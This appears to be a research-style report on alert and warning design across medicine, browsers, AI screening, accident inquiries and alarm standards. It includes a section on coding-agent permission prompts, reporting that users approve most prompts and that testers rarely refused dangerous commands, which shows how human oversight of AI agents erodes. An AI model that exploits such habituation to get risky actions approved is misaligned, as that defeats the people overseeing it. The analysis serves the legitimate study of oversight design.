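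The share of users who turned back rose from 31% to 58% in a field experiment with Google's new warning, and from 37% to 62% when Google released it to everyone, SecurityWeek reports. But users understood the new warning hardly any better than the old one. They were following the page's layout, and would probably have done so just as readily if the warning had been false.

On most websites, a user who turns back needlessly loses only a visit to a page, but in the Philadelphia trial, a clinician who obeyed a false alert could leave a patient without an urgent drug. A design that makes one option much easier than the other is therefore safest when the easy option does little harm if the alert is wrong. The researchers who studied the browser warning also worried that some users with good reason to continue would not find the "Advanced" button. A designer who hides an override should check that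 people can find it in an emergency.

People also heed many of the warnings their web browsers show them. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* analysed more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections. These rates are far below those for drug alerts, perhaps because most people rarely see browser warnings and can easily visit another site instead.

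The browser's records show what users clicked but not why. In *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings*, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) therefore asked more than 6,000 users for their reasons when a real warning appeared. Hospitals could do the same with a small sample of prescribers, although each question would interrupt them again.

### Sorting alerts by severity

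Hospitals can also reserve forceful alerts for the most serious dangers. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) analysed 71,350 alerts from one year to compare two academic medical centres that used the same service to check for drug interactions. One centre displayed alerts differently according to severity and blocked the most severe drug combinations, while the other displayed all alerts the same way.

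| Alerts | Accepted with severity levels | Accepted without levels |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

The 100% figure shows only that the block worked, since clinicians could not refuse. The result for moderately severe alerts is more informative, because clinicians at both hospitals could refuse those. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a presentation of these results, suggests that clinicians whose alerts had severity levels had less alert fatigue because they saw fewer interruptive alerts. That is plausible, but the researchers compared only two hospitals and did not assign the designs at random, so differences in staff, patients or the rest of the software could explain part of the gap. Paterno and colleagues measured how often clinicians accepted alerts, and acceptance rates have the same weakness as override rates.

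Severity levels do not show how likely an interaction is in a particular patient. The teaching hospital's alerts were all "very severe", yet prescribers overrode most of them. A patient who stopped taking one of the two drugs yesterday may be in little danger from even the worst interaction. Sorting by severity therefore works best when the software also removes alerts that do not apply to the patient.

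Fernandes and colleagues propose adding a confidence signal to hospital alarms. Their software uses clues such as a low battery, old electrodes or a patient who has just moved in bed to estimate the probability that an alarm is false, and it can show this estimate with the alarm. They tested the software in a simulated intensive care unit, so nobody yet knows whether nurses would use the estimate well. A nurse might ignore a true alarm from a patient whose electrodes were old.

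### An alert only when the radiologist disagrees

The largest study of AI signals in daily use followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites in Germany's breast cancer screening programme from July 2021 to February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either radiologist saw something suspicious, a group of radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall her for more tests.

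The AI gave each examination a score from 0 to 1, which the radiologists never saw. The software turned the scores into two signals:

- It put a "normal" label in the worklist beside the least suspicious examinations, about 59% of those read with AI support.
- It kept a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist read these images without help, and an alert appeared only if the radiologist called them normal. The alert marked the suspicious area and asked the radiologist to reconsider.

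The AI gave no label to the remaining 39% or so of examinations. This hides the kind of uncertain predictions that made radiologists less accurate in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. It also makes a missing label less misleading, because radiologists can take it to mean that the AI was not confident enough to label the examination normal.

The safety net produced these results among 260,739 women whose images at least one radiologist read with AI support:

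| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| AI rated the images highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called them normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed the assessment | 1,077 |
| Radiologists recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

About one safety-net alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis, and the same share of drug alerts justified action in older patients. But radiologists changed their assessment after 48% of the safety-net alerts, while prescribers at the hospitals described earlier accepted only about 10% of drug alerts. The safety-net alert appeared for fewer than one woman in a hundred, so radiologists had little chance to tire of it. It also marked a place to check, and accepting it usually meant only that colleagues would discuss the case. A low positive predictive value may be tolerable when alerts are rare and easy to check.

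Eisemann and colleagues state that without the alerts, radiologists would have missed the 204 cancers, which made up 12% of all those found in the AI group. A second radiologist read every case, though, and might have caught some of them. On the other hand, some of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected may have marked real cancers. The researchers planned to check this over two to three years of follow-up.

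It is harder to tell whether the "normal" label made radiologists less careful. The AI also rated the images in the control group, whose radiologists used ordinary software, so researchers can compare the two groups on the examinations it rated normal.

| Examinations the AI rated normal | Read with AI support | Read without AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed by the group of radiologists | 5.2% | 5.1% |
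| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |

At the control group's rate, radiologists with AI support would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. The label may have led them to overlook some, as wrong "Normal" labels did in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment. But they referred slightly more of these women for discussion and recall, which suggests that they did not simply accept the label. The gap could also be due to chance, since the numbers are small, or to differences between the radiologists in the two groups, which the figures do not account for.

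Radiologists took a median of 16 seconds to read examinations labelled normal, 30 seconds for those without a label, and 99 seconds for those with a safety-net alert. The label may have saved time, but normal images are also easier to read. The researchers could not measure reading times in the control group, so they could not separate the two explanations.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. Recall rates were 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The recall comparison depends heavily on the adjustment, since the unadjusted rates were 44.5 with AI and 38.4 without.

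The researchers had to adjust their analysis because the radiologists chose which software to use for each examination, and some could already see the "normal" labels when they chose. Some read the examinations labelled "normal" with the AI software and then switched to their ordinary software for the rest, partly because the ordinary software had better tools for studying suspicious images. As a result, the control group contained more of the cases where cancer was likely. The team reran the analysis in several ways and got similar results, which makes the gain in detection more credible, although adjustment cannot fully replace random assignment.

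Radiologists also received the label, the safety net and the new software together, so the overall comparison cannot separate their effects. The 204 cancers amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women, so the safety net could account for most of the gain of 1.0 per 1,000. More than half of that gain was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that does not always become dangerous, so some women may have had treatment they did not need.

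### Staff who corrected wrong risk scores

A software fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to study how staff respond to wrong scores in real cases. The hotline's workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began seeing a risk score between 1 and 20, calculated from government records. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the software labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

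Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the software displayed scores that were too low or too high. Most were close to the correct score, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020).

The tool changed workers' decisions. Before its introduction, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label; afterwards, they investigated 71%. But they still closed 34% of all cases that carried the label, and 43% of those that carried it by mistake.

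Workers were better at spotting scores that were too low. They investigated almost 60% of the cases that had a displayed score of 11 to 15 but a higher correct score, compared with about 30% of the other cases displayed in that range. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and 15% of the others. Even when the displayed removal risk was more than 12 points too low, workers were as likely to investigate the most serious cases as when the label appeared correctly.

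The workers may have judged each case on its facts without noticing that any score was wrong, since they had heard the caller and could open the same records that the software had misread. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that the workers had learned to do the job without a score. New staff who had always had one might be less able to correct its errors. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. A list of reasons might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded workers that they did not need to open the records.

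The workers could correct for this fault unusually easily, because they could still see the information that the software was missing. De-Arteaga and colleagues also defined a wrong score as one that differed from the model's intended score, which could itself be wrong about the child. The fault did not affect cases at random, so cases with wrong scores may have differed in other ways. The study is good evidence that experienced staff with independent information can resist a prominent risk rating, but it does not show that human checks work in general.

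### Approval prompts and habituation

Programmers now face a similar task when they use coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many agents ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes for a whole task. Plans appear less often than permission prompts, and users may reject a plan because they want a different feature rather than because it is dangerous.

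The 97% figure has the same weakness as an override rate. If 97% of commands were safe, a user who judged every command correctly would approve 97% of them. Anthropic therefore commissioned a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and each saw one permission prompt for an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 (14%) refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

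Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This drop fits habituation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic was also promoting the automated check as a replacement for the prompts. Still, a refusal rate of 14% is so low that these reservations are unlikely to change the conclusion that testers performed poorly.

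Researchers can measure errors directly with planted commands because they know the right answer to each one. A hospital cannot put dangerous prescriptions into real patients' records, but it could plant them in training records or have pharmacists review a random sample of decisions.

Field studies can also record how people change, disable or avoid alerts. Half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written rules that approve some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the approval prompts switched off. Nurses in some of the studies that Shaw and colleagues reviewed disabled alarms, and German radiologists switched to other software. A typical experiment would miss this behavior because participants have to keep the display the researcher gave them.

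Researchers can also use months of records to check whether an alert's effect fades. In Allegheny County, the share of high-risk cases that workers investigated rose sharply when the tool arrived and stayed higher until the data ended in December 2017, about 16 months later. People therefore do not habituate to every prominent signal. A worker who needs a supervisor's approval to close a case cannot dismiss the label reflexively, and the label appeared on decisions that already required thought.

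A falling response rate can have causes other than habituation. Staff may have learned that an alert is usually false, so ignoring it is partly sensible, as with the cry-wolf effect in the laboratory. They may also have become busier, or the hospital may have started to admit healthier patients. To separate these causes, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and compare their responses to true and false alerts. People who had learned to tell the two apart would dismiss more false alerts and still act on the true ones, while people who had become habituated would dismiss more of both.

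Most of the hospital studies combined all their alerts into a single rate, which hides any such trend. The German results come from radiologists' first months with the AI, and Eisemann and colleagues expect that the radiologists' behaviour may change as they get used to it.

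## What accident and incident reports show

After a disaster, investigators can often use logs, recordings and interviews to reconstruct what an operator saw and when. Their reports cover emergencies that researchers cannot stage in a laboratory and that happen too rarely to produce statistics like those on hospital alerts. A good report can establish that a poor display contributed to one disaster, but not how often such displays cause harm.

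Accident reports usually lack a comparison group, because investigators study the crew that had the accident and seldom study crews that managed safely with the same display. Hindsight also makes the critical reading stand out to investigators, although the operator saw it among hundreds of others. Most accidents have several causes, and removing any one might have prevented the harm, so a display can be a cause without being the main one.

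The cases below differ in how the signal failed and in how good the evidence is.

| How the signal failed | Case | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information was hard to reach | Three Mile Island, 1979; USS Vincennes, 1988 | Official inquiries |
| A label appeared without its doubt | Patriot missile and British Tornado, 2003 | Official inquiries |
| A prominent caveat did not prevent the error | Arrests after face-recognition searches | Police documents, a legal settlement and press investigations |
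| A cancellation did not reach the person acting | Baltimore County school, 2025 | School statements and press accounts |
| Staff may have read silence as clearance | Minab school strike, 2026 | A UN inquiry, and press accounts of an unpublished Pentagon review |

*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) also mentions a case in which a US analyst's chatbot wrongly reported that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. The table leaves this case out because the interface's role is unknown.

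### Information that was hard to reach

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when a fault stopped the flow of water to the steam generators. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. About half of the reactor's core melted.

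A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny reported on the accident in October 1979. It found that the operators had wrongly concluded that the valve was closed because a light on the control panel had gone out. The light showed only that the valve had lost the electric power that had opened it. No instrument directly showed the valve's position. The escaping water was filling a drain tank, but the gauges for that tank were behind the main panel, where the operators couldn't see them.

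The operators also faced the flood of alarms described earlier, and the commission criticised the lack of any way to suppress the unimportant ones. It also found that the printer listing the alarms had fallen more than two and a half hours behind events, so operators could not have relied on it to check the sequence of alarms.

Moving the tank gauges to the front might have helped, but the operators also discounted a warning sign they saw. The pipe leading from the valve was unusually hot, which suggested that the valve was open. The valve had been leaking before the accident, so they were used to high temperatures there and blamed the leak. A supervisor arriving for the next shift suspected the valve, and at 6:22 a.m. the operators closed a backup valve, which stopped the loss of water. The supervisor had no better display than the others but was new to the problem. A larger temperature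 gauge might therefore have changed little, and a larger version of the misleading light would probably have made the operators more certain that the valve was closed.

The commission's report also describes an earlier incident that allows a rough comparison. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio. Operators there recognised the problem after about 20 minutes, and the reactor, which was running at only 9% of full power, was not damaged. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors then urged it to give operators clearer instructions, but the company did not do so before the accident at Three Mile Island. The commission blamed poor training and procedures as well as the control room, and the earlier incident supports that view because it shows that a stuck valve did not have to lead to reactor damage.

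On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and some of them reported that it was descending towards the ship, although the ship's own recordings showed that it was climbing. The Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

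The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's combat system worked as designed and measured the altitude correctly. However, the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. The crew had to read it as a number on a smaller display and compare several readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The captain had less than four minutes to decide, during a gun battle. In his review of the inquiry, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended work on showing altitude on the large screens.

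The inquiry concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role, and did not treat the display as the main cause. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) likewise says that later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

An upward arrow beside the aircraft's symbol would have been hard to misread and might well have corrected the reports of a descent. But the Vincennes crew had also mistakenly linked a military transponder signal to the airliner, and a climbing F-14 could still have been dangerous. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. His ship was not in the gun battle, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the Vincennes crew's expectations mattered at least as much as where the altitude was displayed.

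### A label without its doubt

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both of the jet's crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew therefore believed a missile was about to hit them, and they had about a minute to respond.

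The system based its classification on the aircraft's speed and flight path. The board found that the software's criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than the threat from Iraq. A track that barely met the criteria would get the same label as one that matched them closely. The crew saw a highly alarming classification, and the board's account mentions no confidence rating to go with it.

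Such labels were likely to be wrong fairly often because real missiles were so rare. In its 2005 review of the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missile attacks and about 41,000 coalition aircraft flights in the campaign. If the software had mistaken one flight in 5,000 for a missile, it would have produced about 8 false "missile" labels alongside 9 true ones, so only about half would have been correct. The true error rate is unknown, and several batteries could track each flight, which would give more chances for error. If Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles, every anti-radiation missile label, including the Tornado's, was false.

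A figure of 50% might not have saved the Tornado, because a crew who believed they had a minute to live might still have fired. The doubt would have helped them only if they could resolve it, and the board found that they had very little means of doing so. The Tornado did not respond when the battery queried its identity, probably because its transponder had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no direct link to the wider network that might have identified the aircraft. The board also found that their training had concentrated on recognising threats, with too little attention to false alarms.

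Ten days later another Patriot shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot, which makes it harder to blame one inexperienced crew. The Defense Science Board said the Patriot operated largely automatically and its operators had learned to trust the software. Neither inquiry could test how the crews would have acted if they had seen a confidence rating. The strongest lesson from the two reports is that the system applied an urgent label too broadly and gave its operators almost no way to check that label.

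### A caveat that people could see

Some police departments have printed a warning on the results of face-recognition searches for suspects. In 2019 the Michigan State Police used the software to search for a match to a blurry image of a shoplifter from a Detroit shop, and sent Detroit police a possible match, Robert Williams. The document carried a warning in bold capital letters that it was "not a positive identification" and did not justify an arrest. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Williams, who was innocent, in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. The city settled with him for $300,000 in 2024.

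The detectives had partly heeded the warning and sought more evidence. They put Williams's photograph in a line-up, and a security contractor picked him out. But the contractor had not seen the theft, only the same video that had produced the match. Even an eyewitness's identification would have been weaker evidence than it seemed, because the software had searched for someone who looked like the thief, so an innocent match could resemble him too.

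Such a line-up can be misleading. Suppose that 5% of matches are correct and that a witness picks the culprit from a line-up 60% of the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent person 10% of the time, an identification raises the chance of guilt from 5% to 24%. If the witness would pick a close lookalike 40% of the time, the chance rises only to about 7%. An investigator who treats the line-up as independent evidence would make the same mistake as the radiologists who double-counted what the AI had seen.

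The 5% figure is plausible. In June 2020 James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, estimated that the software would misidentify people 95% to 97% of the time if officers used it alone. The warning included no such figure. It was the same on every report, like a chatbot's general disclaimer, and it ruled out an arrest based on the match alone but didn't specify what further evidence would be enough.

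A caveat can also disappear as information passes from one document to another. In January 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after face recognition identified them, without independent evidence linking them to the crime. One police report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match". A prosecutor or judge who read only that report would have had no reason to suspect that the match was uncertain.

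These cases show that a conspicuous warning is not enough to prevent a wrongful arrest. The warning may still have led some detectives to drop weak leads, but nobody has counted how many. Wrongful arrests are also easier to find than cases in which police investigated further and cleared the suspect, so the known cases cannot provide an error rate.

### A cancellation that did not reach the principal

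In the Baltimore County case described earlier, safety staff cancelled the October 2025 gun alert at Kenwood High School within two minutes. The principal, who had enlarged the image of a student with a bag of crisps, did not notice the cancellation in time. According to her letter to families, she contacted the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Armed officers then handcuffed and searched the student.

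If this account is right, the correct information existed before anyone called the police. The alert got the principal's attention and gave her a picture to study, but the cancellation only changed the status of an alert she had already opened, and was apparently less noticeable. The designer of such a system could make the enlarged image close or turn grey when someone cancels the alert, and could require the principal to acknowledge the change. Notifying everyone who had received the original alert, including any police officer already on the way, would be even safer.

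Sending an alert before staff finish reviewing it is reasonable, because two minutes can matter if the gun is real. The principal would then need to know that the review was still under way. A label such as "Possible weapon, review in progress" would show her that the weapon was unconfirmed and that she should expect another message.

The superintendent and the software company both said the system had worked as intended, because it had raised an alert for people to review. That reasonably describes the software and the reviewers, but the process as a whole still sent armed police to a student who was carrying a snack. The public evidence comes mainly from the school's statements and press reports. Without the full message logs, it is hard to judge whether the main fault was the screen, the lack of a phone call from the safety staff, or unclear rules about who should contact the police.

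### Silence read as clearance

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The strike has become a prominent example of possible overreliance on AI, but much of the evidence about the software comes from anonymous officials. O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

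In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, while Iranian state media reported 168, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Later counts are lower. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026).

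The published official findings come from a UN fact-finding mission, which reported in September 2026 that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, The Korea Times reports. According to Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the mission found that US forces had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site without sufficiently verifying it. The US government did not answer the mission's requests for information and has not accepted responsibility. These findings concern the decision to strike and do not establish what the targeting software displayed.

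Press accounts trace the error to old records. The school stood inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guard naval base until a wall separated them at some point between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Just Security describes news reports of a preliminary US inquiry that blamed outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. By 2018, satellite images showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, but US databases still listed the site as military.

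In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019. According to Torpey's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, and the remarks never reached the people who planned the strike. An operator at Three Mile Island could have walked behind the panel to read the tank gauges, but the strike planners could not have found the analyst's remarks by opening a details panel or scrolling further. A more prominent display would not have helped until someone connected the two systems.

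The planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps the military choose targets. It cut hours of work on target lists to minutes. The site was entered into Maven with other candidates, and the software recommended it as a target for the first day. Officials involved in the unpublished Pentagon review told Bloomberg, for a September report, that some personnel had relied too heavily on the software. Some users had expected it to flag stale records or contradictory intelligence, though it is unclear why.

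If this is accurate, those users were relying on silence from a system that may not have checked the records. Silence was informative in the 1,000-case example because the system had examined every case. If a system does not check for a problem, its silence is not evidence about whether the problem exists, however accurate the system is at other tasks.

Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. Two people familiar with its contracts said that the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the data. Palantir's position and the officials' account could both be true, because software can meet its contract while its users expect it to do more. A line on each target reading "Age of intelligence not checked" would have exposed that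 misunderstanding. The date of the latest confirmed evidence could also have served as a confidence signal, with no AI needed to calculate it. The press accounts do not describe the screens in enough detail to show whether Maven displayed either.

In March, however, sources told Semafor that people rather than AI were responsible for the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's report that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

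The CNN report bears on the theory that people were misled by the lack of a flag from Maven, because officials who had already dismissed warnings about old intelligence might have dismissed a flag too. But senior officials may have known of the general problem while the staff preparing individual targets trusted the software to find specific errors. In that case, a flag could have helped the staff without changing the officials' decision to hurry. Only the full Pentagon report or testimony from the people involved could show who knew what.

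The military also had very little time and very few staff to check targets. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said this pace had reduced the time for further confirmation. The US Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, Torpey reports, and no member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site before the strike. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target.

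Since the strike, the military and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which also draws on Bloomberg. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It still cannot correct the official databases, so the same wrong record could reappear in another system. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new features had already caught some anomalies.

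The value of these flags will depend on whether analysts have time to check them. Suppose that Maven flagged 300 of 1,000 targets, that three of the 300 were civilian buildings, and that each check took ten minutes. Checking all 300 would take 50 hours, which would be well worth it to find the three civilian buildings. A team preparing a target list over several weeks could easily do this, but one person could not do it on the day of the attack. Analysts might also start to check the flags less carefully, since 99 of every 100 would be false alarms.

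The new features also give users a better reason to trust an unflagged target, which could make any remaining errors harder to catch. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has published how many stale records the features miss. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards. To measure what the flags miss, reviewers would have to examine a sample of the targets Maven did not flag, ideally before a strike.

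## What standards, laws and design guidance require

Pilots, nurses and plant operators had too many alarms long before AI, so regulators and standards bodies wrote rules on which alarms may interrupt them. Most of these rules grade an alarm by how serious the danger is and how soon someone must respond. They include much less on how likely the alarm is to be true. Newer AI laws let designers put a confidence signal almost anywhere.

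### Cockpit alerts

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates alerts in airliners. Its current rule took effect in January 2011 and replaced one from 1977, which prescribed separate coloured lights and which the FAA had never amended. The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) sets out three levels:

| Level | What the crew must do | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice and respond immediately | Red |
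| Caution | Notice immediately and respond later | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Notice, and perhaps respond later | Any except red or green |

Cockpit warnings and cautions must attract attention through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. Designers must limit the use of red, amber and yellow for anything other than alerts, prevent unnecessary alerts, and ensure that each alert stops when its cause is gone. Pilots must be able to silence a faulty alert, but only in a way that they would not do by reflex. When an alert has been silenced, the display must show this clearly.

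The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), a guide to complying with the rule, also covers where alerts should appear. The most urgent warnings, such as one for flying too close to the ground, should appear in each pilot's main field of view with their own voice message or tone. Advisories should appear where pilots look from time to time. Pilots may clear a message while the problem continues, but they should be able to recall it, and the display or their procedures should make clear that messages are stored out of view. The same principle would make a details panel safer, because operators would know that a problem could remain even when the screen showed no warnings.

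Cockpits also have a simple confidence signal, the failure flag, which marks a reading that pilots should not trust. Under the guide, whether a failure needs an alert depends on what other information the crew has. Losing the only sensor should produce an alert, but losing one of several may not need to. The FAA reports that a team working on failure flags on the main flight display held fifteen meetings before recommending a common policy. An AI's confidence is harder to regulate because it can take any value between "valid" and "failed".

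### Medical alarms

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 60601-1-8, the main standard for alarms on medical equipment. In an amendment to it, IEC (2012) sets an alarm's priority by the harm that could follow if nobody responds and how soon that harm could begin:

| Possible harm | Immediate | Prompt | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
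| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Discomfort or minor reversible injury | Medium | Low | Low, or no alarm |

Har-El's *Subclause 6.1.2*, an annotated copy of the standard's rationale, gives examples of how quickly harm can occur. A patient whose heart has stopped could die within seconds or minutes, so the harm is immediate. A failed feeding pump causes harm only after many minutes or hours. The rationale advises manufacturers to choose the lowest alarm priority that the risk allows and notes that many devices need no high-priority alarm.

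Under a later amendment (IEC, 2020), a high-priority alarm is meant to interrupt the operator's current work, a medium-priority one to make the operator re-plan that work, and a low-priority one to affect only later plans. The amendment defines an alarm as "clinically actionable" if a panel of experts would agree that someone must act, within the time its priority implies, to prevent harm. Alarms about something the nurse already knows do not qualify. Hospitals could apply this test to a sample of their alarms, much as pharmacists reviewed a sample of overrides at the teaching hospital described earlier.

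IEC (2020) acknowledges that staff disable alarms mainly because so many are false, but according to the Johner Institute, a consultancy, its standard sets no specific requirement for how accurate alarms must be. A device could therefore follow the rules on colour and sound even if most of its alarms were false.

Two passages in the rationale address uncertainty. One advises manufacturers to consider how reliably an alarm detects the real event when they set its priority. The other, in Har-El's *A.1 General guidance*, suggests displaying a symbol when the software cannot classify the data. Like a failure flag, the symbol distinguishes a missing result from a normal one.

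### Limits on alarm rates

Refineries, chemical plants and power stations follow the American standard ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682, or the guide EEMUA 191 (*Alarm Systems*, fourth edition, 2024). In these industries, an alarm must indicate a problem that requires the operator to act. Aviation and medicine are less strict, because their lowest alert level may require only awareness.

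The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) brings together the targets from all three documents. They allow each operator about one alarm every ten minutes on average and no more than ten in any ten minutes. About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) shows how far real plants were from these targets:

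| | Target | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Most alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| Share with high priority | 5% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

An operator at the target levels would get about seven high-priority alarms a day. At the oil and gas levels, the operator would get 420, or one every three and a half minutes, and could no longer use the label to decide what to do first.

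The limit of one alarm every ten minutes comes from an estimate of how long an operator needs to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant recover. The IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust the targets to their own work. For comparison, a single bed at Johns Hopkins produced 350 alerts a day, more than twice the limit for one plant operator.

A rate limit counts true and false alarms alike, so a system can meet it even when most of its alarms are false. If the 67 flags in the 1,000-case example arrived over a twelve-hour shift, they would appear about once every 11 minutes and meet the limit, although 49 of them are false. A manager can also meet the limit by removing useful alarms. The stricter alarm in the Berlin chemical-plant experiment raised half as many alerts but missed more faults.

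### Which rules rest on evidence

The rules differ in detail but agree that an alarm should appear only when someone needs to act or at least to know, that the top level should be rare, and that an alarm's urgency should match the harm and the time available to respond. Detection theory supports the emphasis on harm, but in that theory the best threshold for an alarm also depends on how likely the event is, which most of these rules leave out.

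The FAA says that it derived its guide from its own and the industry's experience, and the IEC describes its decisions as an international consensus of opinion. The IEC developed the medical alarm standard with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and all 15 ISO members that voted on the 2020 amendment approved it. Agreement among experienced engineers and pilots is valuable because they know of failures that cannot be reproduced in a laboratory, but it is a poor way to decide whether 5% or 10% of alarms should be high priority.

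The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes the basis of its advice easier to check by naming the source of every guideline in its *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700). The NRC says it drew on existing standards, experiments and plant experience, followed by peer review. Where the evidence was too thin for a detailed guideline, it left the matter to case-by-case review. The guidelines are not requirements, so reviewers can accept a design that departs from them. That flexibility suits the evidence, since the simulator test in Norway found little difference in performance between tiles, lists and diagrams.

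The table compares the main rules with the experiments and field studies described earlier.

| Rule | Relevant findings | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm only when someone must act or know | False alarms made people respond more slowly or less often; people missed fewer faults when an alarm stopped giving weak alerts | Good, though mostly from students |
| Keep the top level rare | Radiologists changed their assessment after 48% of rare safety-net alerts; prescribers accepted more alerts at a hospital that sorted them by severity | Moderate, from comparisons without random assignment |
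| Allow one alarm per ten minutes and 5% with high priority | None of the studies tested these numbers | Expert agreement |
| Make urgent alarms seem more urgent | People respond more often to alarms that seem urgent | Good for response, weaker for fewer errors |
| Use two senses | Drivers responded sooner to a spoken alert than to the same words on the dashboard | Indirect, because no group had both |
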